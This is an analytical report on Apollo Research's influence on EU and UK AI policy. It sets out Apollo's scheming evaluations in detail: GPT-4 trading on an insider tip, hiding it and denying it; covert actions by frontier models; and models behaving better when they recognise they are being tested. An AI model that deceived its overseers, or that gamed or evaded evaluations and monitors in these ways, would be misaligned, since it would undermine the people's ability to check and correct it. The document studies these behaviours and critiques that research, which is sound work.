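# Apollo Research's advice to EU and UK policymakers on AI

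## Apollo Research and the EU and UK bodies it advises

Apollo Research, launched in May 2023, is a London-based organisation that tests advanced AI models for deception and advises governments on the risks. Its staff have extensively briefed the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the companies that make such models under the EU's AI Act. Apollo had about 35 people in Europe in 2026, which is small for an organisation that hopes to shape the rules for some of the world's richest companies. Its influence can be judged by comparing what it asked for, and when, with what officials then adopted.

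Apollo's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Its main subject is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. Scheming is hard to test for because a scheming model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo most wants governments to prepare for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

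### From a research project to a company

In its launch announcement of 29 May 2023, Apollo Research (2023) said it would audit the models of leading AI companies and offer technical expertise to officials who draft auditing rules. It was worried about models that seem to share their developers' aims but do not, and that hide this from the people overseeing them. It proposed to look for such models through behavioural tests and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It also suggested that a small group might influence lawmakers by showing them a model failing and demonstrating that a test can catch the failure. Seven people signed the version on the forum LessWrong, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023). The first signatory, Marius Hobbhahn, is now chief executive.

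Apollo had six technical staff when it wrote a 2023 funding appeal, Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. By its first anniversary it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, funded by seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts, according to its one-year review (Apollo Research, 2024). In the same review, Apollo reported that fundraising took up much of the leadership's time and that some people it wanted to hire went to industry instead. A job advertisement for a 2026 start, Apollo Research's *People Ops, Associate/Senior Associate*, lists about 35 staff in London and elsewhere in Europe. A San Francisco office had three more people in May 2026, and Apollo hoped to have at least ten there by the end of the year.

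Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026*, which announced that office, also reported a change of research priorities. Apollo now puts the "science of scheming", the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, ahead of evaluations. It argues that tests of today's models cannot predict what the next generation will do. Governments that have built policy around such tests could reasonably ask Apollo how much it thinks this limits the tests' usefulness.

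Apollo began as a project of Rethink Priorities, a US nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor, so it operated under the sponsor's charitable status. On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The 2023 funding appeal had already set out a plan to convert within a year. Apollo said that demand for its research and testing was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve it. The new company raised a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y and set up a separate team to build products, beginning with software that monitors AI coding agents, so Apollo now has a commercial stake in the field on which it advises.

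The company reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. The board had only three seats at the time, so only one mission director took office, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been an official adviser to Apollo since at least April 2024. Philanthropy still funds part of the governance work. When it made the announcement, Apollo had not decided what to do with the old nonprofit entity, but it committed to spending the remaining funds in line with its mission.

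Charlotte Stix leads the governance team as Chief Governance Officer, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page. Before joining Apollo, she worked in the European Commission's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Unit, where she oversaw projects worth €18 million and contributed to the EU's AI strategy, according to New America's *Charlotte Stix*. Informatik 2021's *Charlotte Stix*, a conference biography, adds that she coordinated the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts that advised the Commission. People usually supply such biographies themselves, but these name specific posts. Her experience helps to explain why a London start-up could get a hearing in Brussels, but it is not evidence of Apollo's influence, because the expert group finished its work in 2020, three years before Apollo existed.

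Her team's work extends beyond Europe. Apollo Research's undated summary, *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*, describes research on internal deployment (the use of an AI system only within the company that developed it), on loss of control, and on ways of connecting test results to government action. One of the team's recurring ideas is the precursory capability, a smaller capability that forms part of a dangerous one and can serve as an early warning. The team also writes about US defence procurement and gives private briefings and demonstrations. The contacts it lists include the AI Office, AISI, members of both Houses of Parliament, US intelligence officers and the Korean AI Safety Institute.

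### The UK: an institute without legal powers

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government set up in 2023 to build its own expertise in the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The government announced the institute's present name on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. In July 2026, the Prime Minister broke up the science ministry and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet also announced a new "AI Taskforce" in the Prime Minister's office, which is separate from the 2023 taskforce.

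AISI tests models, does research and advises ministers, but it cannot compel developers to do anything. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Pressure to change this grew during 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but declined to rule out legislation. In October the government said it would explore stronger protection against AI risks, including loss of control, through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The plan, described in the Cabinet Office's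 *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), covered incident reporting and essential services such as hospitals and utilities, but did not give AISI the power to demand access to a model.

In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before its release or learn of an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from AISI.

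The government had not granted either request by the start of December. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must keep control of AI. He asked the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, and offered them the institute's help with independent testing. 10 Downing Street's official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions no new statutory powers for AISI.

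The UK has no statute on frontier AI that could include Apollo's proposals. Apollo's advice might still have affected what AISI tests, how it tests, which contractors it hires or what ministers say.

### The EU: binding duties and a regulator

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits or filtering job applications. A separate part concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Apollo's advice to the EU is mostly about this part.

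Every provider of a GPAI model must document it for the AI Office and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable GPAI models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

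Those duties are short and general in the Act. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet the GPAI duties. A company can decline to sign it and show compliance another way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

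artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) outlines what the safety chapter requires of a company that signs. Before release, the company writes a framework stating when it will test, who is responsible, and which risk tiers it will use to decide whether a model is acceptable. It then identifies the model's risks, builds scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model's capabilities and tendencies, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with its tiers, leaving a margin for error because a test may not reveal everything the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must correct it before going ahead. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release.

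Afterwards, the company monitors the model in use and reports serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. It also gives free access to a sufficient number of external evaluators, which are independent organisations that test the model. Apollo is this kind of organisation, so it has a professional interest in how much outside testing the rules require.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model, order a recall and impose fines.

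The AI Office can now require access that AISI can only request. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted this difference in status in *Looking ahead*, a brief on cooperation between the AI Office and AISI, and recommended that the two bodies coordinate some of their evaluation work. The AI Office also buys outside expertise. The Irish Times (2026) reported that in late 2025 the Commission awarded contracts to METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and EquiStamp, a US testing company, for tools to help officials judge the risks of powerful models.

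### What came first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 May 2023 | Apollo announces its launch |
| October 2023 | Apollo publishes its recommendations to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce |
| November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice |
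| 2 August 2025 | The GPAI duties begin to apply |
| 20 January 2026 | Apollo announces its conversion to a public benefit corporation |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers begin |

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Apollo was about two weeks old when the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, around six months before the political agreement. Negotiators were still arguing about general-purpose models in the last weeks, so a well-connected newcomer could have tried to affect the text.

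Apollo's own accounts do not suggest that it shaped the original text of the EU AI Act. The history on its website lists British policy work for 2023 but does not mention the EU until 2024, when it refers to the AI Office, which the Commission created early that year. Apollo's May 2024 review listed responses to official consultations in the United States, in Singapore and at the United Nations. Its only European items were outreach to the AI Office and plans for later work, including on technical standards. The list was not exhaustive, and a private conversation in 2023 would probably have left no public trace. But the EU work that Apollo has documented is about carrying out the Act: what the Code should contain, how to read the law's scope, and what regulators should ask to see.

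### Four tests of influence

In the overview of its governance work, Apollo Research writes that its research on dangerous capabilities "has informed and continues to inform legislative frameworks on both sides of the Atlantic", but it does not specify which laws or provisions. "Informed" could mean anything from an official skimming a paper to a drafter copying a clause.

1. Did the advice come before the decision? A paper that appears after officials have settled a text did not cause it. For a document with several drafts, the date that counts is that of the first draft to contain the idea.
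2. Does the official text match the advice in specifics? If both call for companies to test their models, that means very little. An unusual term, the same threshold or the same list of exceptions would mean a good deal more.
3. Did officials credit Apollo? A citation or a contract shows that they knew of its work, though a name in a long list of contributors says nothing about which contribution mattered.
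4. Were others asking for the same thing? If METR, several universities and a few governments wanted the same clause, it would probably have gone in without Apollo.

The last question is the most important and the hardest to satisfy, because advice has influence only if the outcome would have been different without it. Timing is easier to check but is weaker evidence of influence, because almost any adviser who publishes enough will sometimes be early.

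These tests can also miss real influence. Apollo Research's job advertisement for its European work, *EU Policy Researcher*, described most of the organisation's governance output to date as "non-public and shared directly with key decision-makers". A briefing that changed an official's mind would fail the test of credit if nobody wrote it down. The problem is worse in the UK. Successive drafts of the EU's Code show when a phrase was added, but AISI's decisions about what to test leave no such record, so a contract or a citation may be the best evidence available.

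## The test results behind the advice

Apollo's first widely reported experiment gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, a pretend investment portfolio and an illegal way to make money. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn ran it, and members of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce demonstrated it at the Bletchley summit, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. The model is long out of date, but the study is still the clearest example of how Apollo gets from a test to advice.

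### GPT-4 and the insider tip

According to Fortune (2023), GPT-4 played "Alpha", an investment system trading for a fictional firm called WhiteStone Inc. The researchers wrote a long prompt with simulated market data and emails from invented colleagues. One email reported that the firm was struggling and needed to make money. Another passed on news of an unannounced merger. The prompt also contained earlier failed trades and, before each action, a few prewritten lines of reasoning about profit and risk. The model could ask an analysis tool for recommendations, message someone in the firm, or trade. If it traded, it had to explain the decision to its manager.

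The researchers sampled 300 responses. *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates, including those for prompts with less pressure or a warning against breaking the law.

| Condition | Made the illegal trade | Hid the tip from the manager, when it traded |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | about 75% | about 78% |
| Prompt discouraged illegal trades | about 8% | about 95% |
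| No email about the firm's poor performance | 10% | 61% |
| No such email and no failed trades | 0% | no trades to report |

When GPT-4 had hidden the tip, the researchers asked it directly whether it had known about the merger before trading. It denied this about 88% of the time. Multiplying the three rates for the original prompt suggests that roughly half of all responses included the trade, the concealment and the denial.

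Removing a single email cut illegal trading from 75% to 10%, which could mean that the behaviour depended on a carefully tuned script. But emails about a bad quarter are ordinary in any firm, so the pressure was not unusual. Discouraging illegal trades mostly worked, but when GPT-4 traded anyway, it concealed the tip more often. It did so 95% of the time, though that figure probably comes from a small number of trades.

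The researchers called the study an existence proof, meaning it showed the behaviour could happen, and declined to estimate how likely it was in practice. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) quote that caveat with approval in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of the whole field.

Apollo Research gave a broader public warning in *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023), saying that increasingly capable AIs that deceive their overseers could lead to loss of human control. It wanted evaluations that would help ensure nobody developed or deployed models able to game safety tests. The trade publication Computing went further with the headline *Rogue AIs' risk to humanity now demonstrated, claim researchers*, although the test of one simulated trader had not demonstrated a risk to humanity.

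Apollo had also made its request before it presented this evidence. Apollo Research's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated 4 October, already called model evaluation a vital lever for reducing risk. This was not improper, since Apollo was founded because of worry about deceptive models. But the experiment illustrated a recommendation Apollo had already made, and officials who watched the demonstration should not have concluded that its result led to the advice.

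### From "can it scheme?" to "what should we do?"

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, November 2024) set out a more careful way to connect tests to decisions. Most of the co-authors worked at Apollo, and one was at AISI. The paper sketched how a developer could build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. The developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that other controls would contain it.

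According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo found a month later that several leading models were capable of scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) concluded that developers could no longer argue in general that their models were unable to scheme. Apollo therefore recommended monitoring the most capable models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This advice follows fairly directly from the result, though it assumes that the written reasoning reveals enough of what drives the model's behaviour.

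Apollo was less sure of itself by June 2025. It had advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, publicly or internally. Apollo admitted in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) that it still did not know whether this advice was adequate or overly cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards would surround it, and had found it hard to extrapolate from artificial scenarios to real use.

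The scores were also ambiguous because the tests did not separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that schemed in 70% of runs might be no more capable of scheming than one that schemed in 30%, only more inclined to do it. Apollo wrote that it found it "hard to make clear real-world recommendations" from such results, a significant admission for an organisation that bases its advice to governments on its tests. It wrote this a few weeks before the Commission published the Code of Practice.

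### Training a model not to scheme

The study that Apollo and OpenAI released in September 2025 was a better experiment. It measured "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The researchers found such actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of principles before acting. The principles ban covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse a task and alert a human if it cannot comply.

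OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. To check that the models had not just learned to handle their training scenarios, the team tested them on 26 evaluations with more than 180 scenarios. Different researchers had built these evaluations independently, using different methods.

The improvement was smaller on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. The company does not fully understand why deception did not fall further. Rare but serious failures remained after the training.

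A fall in observed scheming is hard to interpret because training might remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it better, and the two look the same from outside. Models also became more likely to recognise tests after the anti-scheming training, as they did during ordinary training meant only to make them more capable. OpenAI expects more capable models to recognise tests even more often if training methods stay as they are.

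To check whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task. When they removed o3's remarks about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These figures come from Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy article written with AVERI. They suggest that published test results make models look better behaved than they would be in realistic situations. The effects are much smaller than the thirtyfold fall after training, so test recognition may not explain the whole improvement. However, these numbers don't show how much of the improvement is genuine.

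OpenAI's policy message was that developers should keep their models' reasoning readable, while Apollo Research addressed regulators. The EU's Code of Practice calls for rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty. Apollo argued that evaluation awareness undermines all of these, and concluded that external evaluators need deeper access to models. The experiment supports this conclusion more directly than the insider-trading study supported the 2023 message, because the editing test required such access.

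### Apollo's doubts about its own tests

*We Need a Science of Scheming*, which Apollo Research published in January 2026, lists the remedies Apollo was studying for the problem: making tests more realistic, planting false beliefs in the model, and intervening in its internal workings. Apollo thought these would keep evaluations informative for longer, but that none was likely to work indefinitely.

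Events over the next few months gave this some support. According to its list of results, Apollo declined in February to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The list does not include a reason. In May, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed so far.

Reading a model's reasoning does not catch every case of test recognition. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, but mentions of being tested at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo Research cited this result when it wrote that evaluators with ordinary outside access must now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects the results.

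Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) went further in July, arguing that tests of a finished model "will be insufficient" to assess scheming. A model could escape detection if it chose well when to scheme and humans could not follow its reasoning. The paper said outsiders should therefore also examine how the model developed during training, when signs of scheming may be easier to see. Apollo said it was very uncertain whether they would be, but argued that even a plausible chance justified starting these assessments. It also wrote that the field must now explain to policymakers why evaluations are not enough, having earlier explained why they were needed.

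Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Hobbhahn's view that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal testing. If he is right, tests required just before release would come too late for the danger that most concerns Apollo. In September he testified to the US Senate, and Apollo Research summarised part of his message as a warning that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading.

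Apollo still continued to issue test results. In July it found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. That finding is useful to a developer, but it is only as reassuring as the earlier results on those models. Officials should also consider that Apollo may benefit from the limitations it reports, because each new one creates more work for evaluators and Apollo intends to carry out training-run assessments itself. This does not make the limitations less real, and OpenAI, which has no obvious interest in inviting more inspection, described the same problem in 2025.

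### From a test result to a legal duty

Before a model's behaviour in a test can justify a regulation, somebody has to show that the behaviour would also occur outside the test. The insider-trading study could not show this, because it covered only one scenario and the illegal trades stopped when the pressure was removed. OpenAI's data from realistic conversations are better evidence, but the deception in them was mostly mundane, such as a model claiming to have fixed a user's code when it had not.

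Lawmakers' concern about loss of control also depends on the claim that mundane deception in current models will grow into something dangerous. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming, though it expected the potential for harm to grow. Apollo Research argues, on largely theoretical grounds, that deception will get worse because training rewards behaviour that looks good to the overseer, and longer tasks give models more to gain from deception and from acquiring resources. Apollo acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on how likely advanced systems are to scheme.

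A testing requirement also assumes that tests can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest model passes an evaluation 99 times in 100, while a scheming model that recognises tests passes 90 times in 100. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely to come from the honest model, so it should barely change anyone's mind. Evaluation awareness is a serious problem for a regulator because it makes a clean result nearly worthless as evidence, while a bad result remains as alarming as before.

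Apollo can argue for more scrutiny whatever a test finds, because a model that misbehaves is dangerous and one that behaves well may have recognised the test. This is not illogical, but it would be useful for policymakers to ask Apollo which results would lead it to recommend less scrutiny. Control evaluations, which Apollo recommends in addition to tests for scheming, partly address the problem. They examine what could happen if scheming went undetected, so their value does not depend on catching the model scheming.

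Whether the law should require a test, even a perfect one, depends on whether companies would run it anyway, whether they would report the results honestly, and what the requirement would cost. Apollo Research argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for scheming that does not affect their products, and that outsiders have little reason to trust a company's private assurances. These arguments are plausible, but experiments on models cannot settle them because they are about how companies behave.

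How much evidence Apollo needs depends on what it is asking for. Proof that deception can happen is a reasonable basis for telling companies to look for it, because looking takes fairly little effort. It is a much weaker basis for telling a company not to release a particular model. Apollo ran into this difficulty with Claude Opus 4. In hindsight, it would have recommended investigating the source of the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment.

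### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp*, published in July 2025, is the most detailed criticism of this research. Its twelve authors all gave AISI, a British government institute, as their affiliation. AISI also works with Apollo, and one AISI researcher had helped write the 2024 paper on safety cases, so views of the research evidently differed within the institute.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such stories without working out how often apt combinations of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs,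 and funding for the field collapsed.

The critics see the same habits in work on scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that attributes beliefs and intentions to models. They say many studies give a model two conflicting goals in a sinister story, then treat its choice as evidence of scheming. They offer a harmless equivalent in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, and argue that nobody would consider it a threat to humanity for wavering between the two. They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about how he behaves offstage.

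Some of this criticism applies directly to Apollo. The critics object to its claim that models "understand that they are scheming". They note that Apollo labelled its widely cited post on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 3.7 as less rigorous than a paper, but others cited it as firmer evidence anyway. They also criticise a study that Hobbhahn co-wrote, in which models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. That ability does not show that a model can tell when it is being tested itself, just as software can recognise photographs of indoor scenes without detecting whether its own computer is indoors.

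The insider-trading study is stronger than one might expect. It reported rates and varied the pressures, and the trading stopped in the version without pressure. Those comparisons show what triggered the behaviour, but they do not rule out the actor explanation, in which GPT-4 was continuing a story about a desperate trader much as a human writer might. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the related point that researchers stage many of these conflicts, so the findings are easy to misread.

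Summerfield and colleagues try to answer several defences of the research in advance. One is that a single case is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. The critics respond that a single case might be random error, and that researchers need to repeat a result before they can judge the risk. Another defence is that a capability is dangerous whether or not the model is inclined to use it. The critics accept this, but consider a model that schemes only on instruction much less worrying, because people can instruct it not to. A third defence is that the stakes justify acting on weak evidence. The critics answer that judging evidence by its consequences encourages groupthink.

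The critics conceded that the analogy is imperfect because AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are getting cleverer every few months. A study that waits for every control condition may therefore arrive too late to be useful. This matters for policy because officials often have to decide before the science is settled. The critics still thought that the field had put too much emphasis on speed.

Apollo's work with OpenAI, published two months later, answers much of the objection. Apollo and OpenAI defined the behaviour in advance, reported rates across many scenarios, and compared the same models before and after training. The editing experiment also provides some of the missing evidence on evaluation awareness. It showed that o3 behaved differently when its own reasoning mentioned a test, a finding that doesn't depend on whether o3 "knows" anything.

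Apollo announced a research programme in January 2026 that extends this work. Its staff plan to create controlled training set-ups that reward a model for pleasing its grader, and then measure whether the habit grows and spreads. Apollo has also reported that its tests for the precursors of scheming had limited power to predict how models did in its tests for scheming itself. Publishing this negative result reflects well on Apollo's scientific honesty, but the result weakens the case for its advice that governments use precursory capabilities as early warnings.

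These test results do not yet show how often models scheme in ordinary use. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring that rate instead of looking for especially alarming cases. Apollo is building software to monitor deployed models, partly to make its tests more realistic. Publishing how often that monitoring finds scheming would answer the complaint about contrived scenarios more directly than another laboratory test could.

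## Advice and contract work for the UK government

Apollo was less than five months old when it published its first advice to the British government. It had sent two sets of proposals to the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, and it posted them on its website on 4 and 11 October 2023. One set was about the international summit at Bletchley Park, then a month away, and the other was about what the Taskforce should become.

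### A regulator in five steps

Apollo Research's *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce* proposed that the Taskforce should eventually regulate AI safety. Companies look to regulators for standards, Apollo argued, but governments often lack the expertise to write them and rely heavily on outsiders. The Taskforce had staff who could design evaluations, and it had the official backing to put them into use. Apollo suggested five steps by which it could become a regulator:

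1. Act as a hub for evaluation. The Taskforce would coordinate companies, regulators and specialists in Britain, and advise foreign governments on testing.
2. Fund outside research. It would pay academics, charities and companies for open-ended work or for answers to narrow questions, such as how to test a model's hacking ability.
3. Give technical advice that the government must answer. Ministers would have a statutory duty to explain how they would act on the advice or why they rejected it.
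4. Review and inspect models. The Taskforce would begin with subjects that need the backing of the state, such as national security and biosecurity.
5. License AI companies on the government's behalf, if a licensing scheme ever became necessary.

Apollo took the idea of a duty to respond from the Climate Change Act 2008. That Act set up an independent committee to report on Britain's progress in cutting emissions, and ministers have to publish a reply even if they reject the committee's advice. A similar duty for AI would have required little work from the government and left a public record of which technical advice it followed.

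But the model fitted the Taskforce poorly. The Taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose ministers answered to Parliament for it, although Apollo described it as independent. The duty would have obliged those ministers to reply in public to their own staff. To make the duty work, the government would probably have had to separate the Taskforce from DSIT first, which Apollo did not propose.

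Apollo was more cautious about licensing, arguing only that the Taskforce would be the right body to license AI companies if the need arose. It did not argue that Britain should license them, so the government has not, strictly speaking, rejected Apollo's advice by having no licensing scheme.

Apollo stood to benefit from its recommendation to fund outside research. It wanted grants and contracts to be open to organisations like itself, and it had a contract by the following May. Most research groups would give a government the same advice, and it was reasonable advice for a new body with few staff.

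Apollo also wanted the Taskforce to focus on national security and on large-scale failures, for example in energy or communications networks that had come to depend on AI. It suggested evaluations and demonstrations in biosecurity, cybersecurity, misinformation, psychological operations and political persuasion. It proposed that the Taskforce write response plans with GCHQ and SIS, Britain's signals and foreign intelligence agencies, for incidents such as the illegal spread of a model. It also proposed a confidential process, run with AI companies, through which the Taskforce could screen strategically sensitive information and halt its publication.

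The power to halt publication was the most drastic idea in the paper, and Apollo gave it one sentence. The idea had some basis, since some AI research could plausibly help people build weapons. But Apollo did not explain who would decide what was sensitive or how a researcher could appeal, so a government that took the idea seriously would have had to work out almost all of the details itself.

### Three proposals for Bletchley

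For the summit, Apollo Research wanted the Taskforce to prepare teaching materials for policymakers on safety throughout the life of an AI system. The Taskforce would hold two linked expert roundtables, one on risk assessments that developers carry out before training and the other on staged release, in which developers gradually widen access to a model. The result would be a brief of at most four pages recording where the experts agreed and disagreed.

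Apollo also proposed live demonstrations of serious risks, to show delegates how evaluations could detect them. Each testing organisation would present its methods and findings, then take questions on a panel. Apollo particularly wanted researchers who had written about the weaknesses of evaluations to take part. Although it was trying to persuade governments to rely on testing, it also wanted delegates to learn the limits of current tests.

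The remaining proposal was a session on computing power. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, so governments can use that amount as a rough guide to which models need the closest oversight. Apollo warned against relying on it too heavily. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of performance, so a fixed threshold would let some dangerous models through.

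Apollo also hoped that countries would commit to "explore international alignment" on how to classify AI risks, who is responsible for them, and how to enforce the rules. This commitment is worded so loosely that it would be hard to tell whether a government had failed to meet it.

### What the government took up

The Taskforce published a progress report on 7 September 2023, a few weeks before Apollo published its proposals. The table's information on what was already under way comes from that report.

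| Apollo's proposal | In the September 2023 report? | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub for evaluation | Partly: the Taskforce was hiring testers and had outside partners | AISI has a large testing team, publishes its testing software and has worked with its US counterpart |
| Research funding | Partly: partnerships, but no grant scheme | AISI funds outside work through grants and contracts |
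| Advice that ministers must answer | No | AISI advises ministers, who have no statutory duty to reply |
| Reviews and inspections | Partly: leading companies had promised access to their models | AISI tests models by agreement and cannot demand access |
| Licensing, if needed | No | No licensing scheme |
| Focus on national security | Yes: senior security officials sat on the advisory board | National security is central to AISI's work |
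| Power to halt sensitive publications | No | AISI has no power to compel developers |
| Incident response plans with intelligence agencies | No, but the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board | The government said in October 2026 that it would explore incident reporting |
| Teaching materials for the summit | No | Absent from the Taskforce's account of its summit plans |
| Live demonstrations | Partly: the Taskforce was preparing research for the summit | The Taskforce gave demonstrations, including Apollo's |
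| Session on computing power | No | Absent from the same account, though AISI later used computing power to help choose which models to test |

The government carried out most of Apollo's recommendations that needed no new law and none that needed an Act of Parliament. It could easily have done the same even if no official had read Apollo's papers. A ministry can hire testers and award grants within its existing budget, but it needs time in Parliament and agreement across government to create a regulator.

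The national-security advice is the easiest to assess. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced an advisory board that included GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler, a deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Apollo congratulated the Taskforce on this board in its paper, so it must have finished the paper after the board was public. Apollo was encouraging the Taskforce to continue in a direction it had already chosen.

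The government had also accepted the argument for independent testing. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, wrote in the same report that a neutral third party had to develop evaluations, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already promised the Taskforce access to their models. Apollo agreed with all of this, but so did most of the Taskforce's partner organisations.

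The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, fifteen days after Apollo published its plan for a regulator. On timing alone, Apollo's advice could have contributed. But the government asked the institute to understand the risks of advanced AI and support their governance, and gave it no enforcement powers. This was the main difference from Apollo's plan, which envisaged the research body as a step towards a regulator.

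Funding for outside research came later. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced up to £8.5 million in grants for AI safety research under AISI's direction, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. AISI later set up a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Both fit Apollo's recommendation, but it was so general that almost any research programme would have fitted it.

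Some of AISI's later thinking resembles Apollo's more closely. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review of its first year of testing, AISI explained that it used computing power as a rough guide to which models to test, and that this might miss other risky systems. Apollo had given the same warning in its 2023 summit proposals. However, the relationship between computing power and capability was common knowledge among AI researchers, and the EU put a computing threshold in the AI Act without any documented help from Apollo.

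A year after the summit, AISI also wrote that a more sophisticated approach than its current one would test systems at intervals throughout their life, for example when a model in training overtakes the best existing one. Apollo had wanted policymakers to think about the whole life of a system, starting before training.

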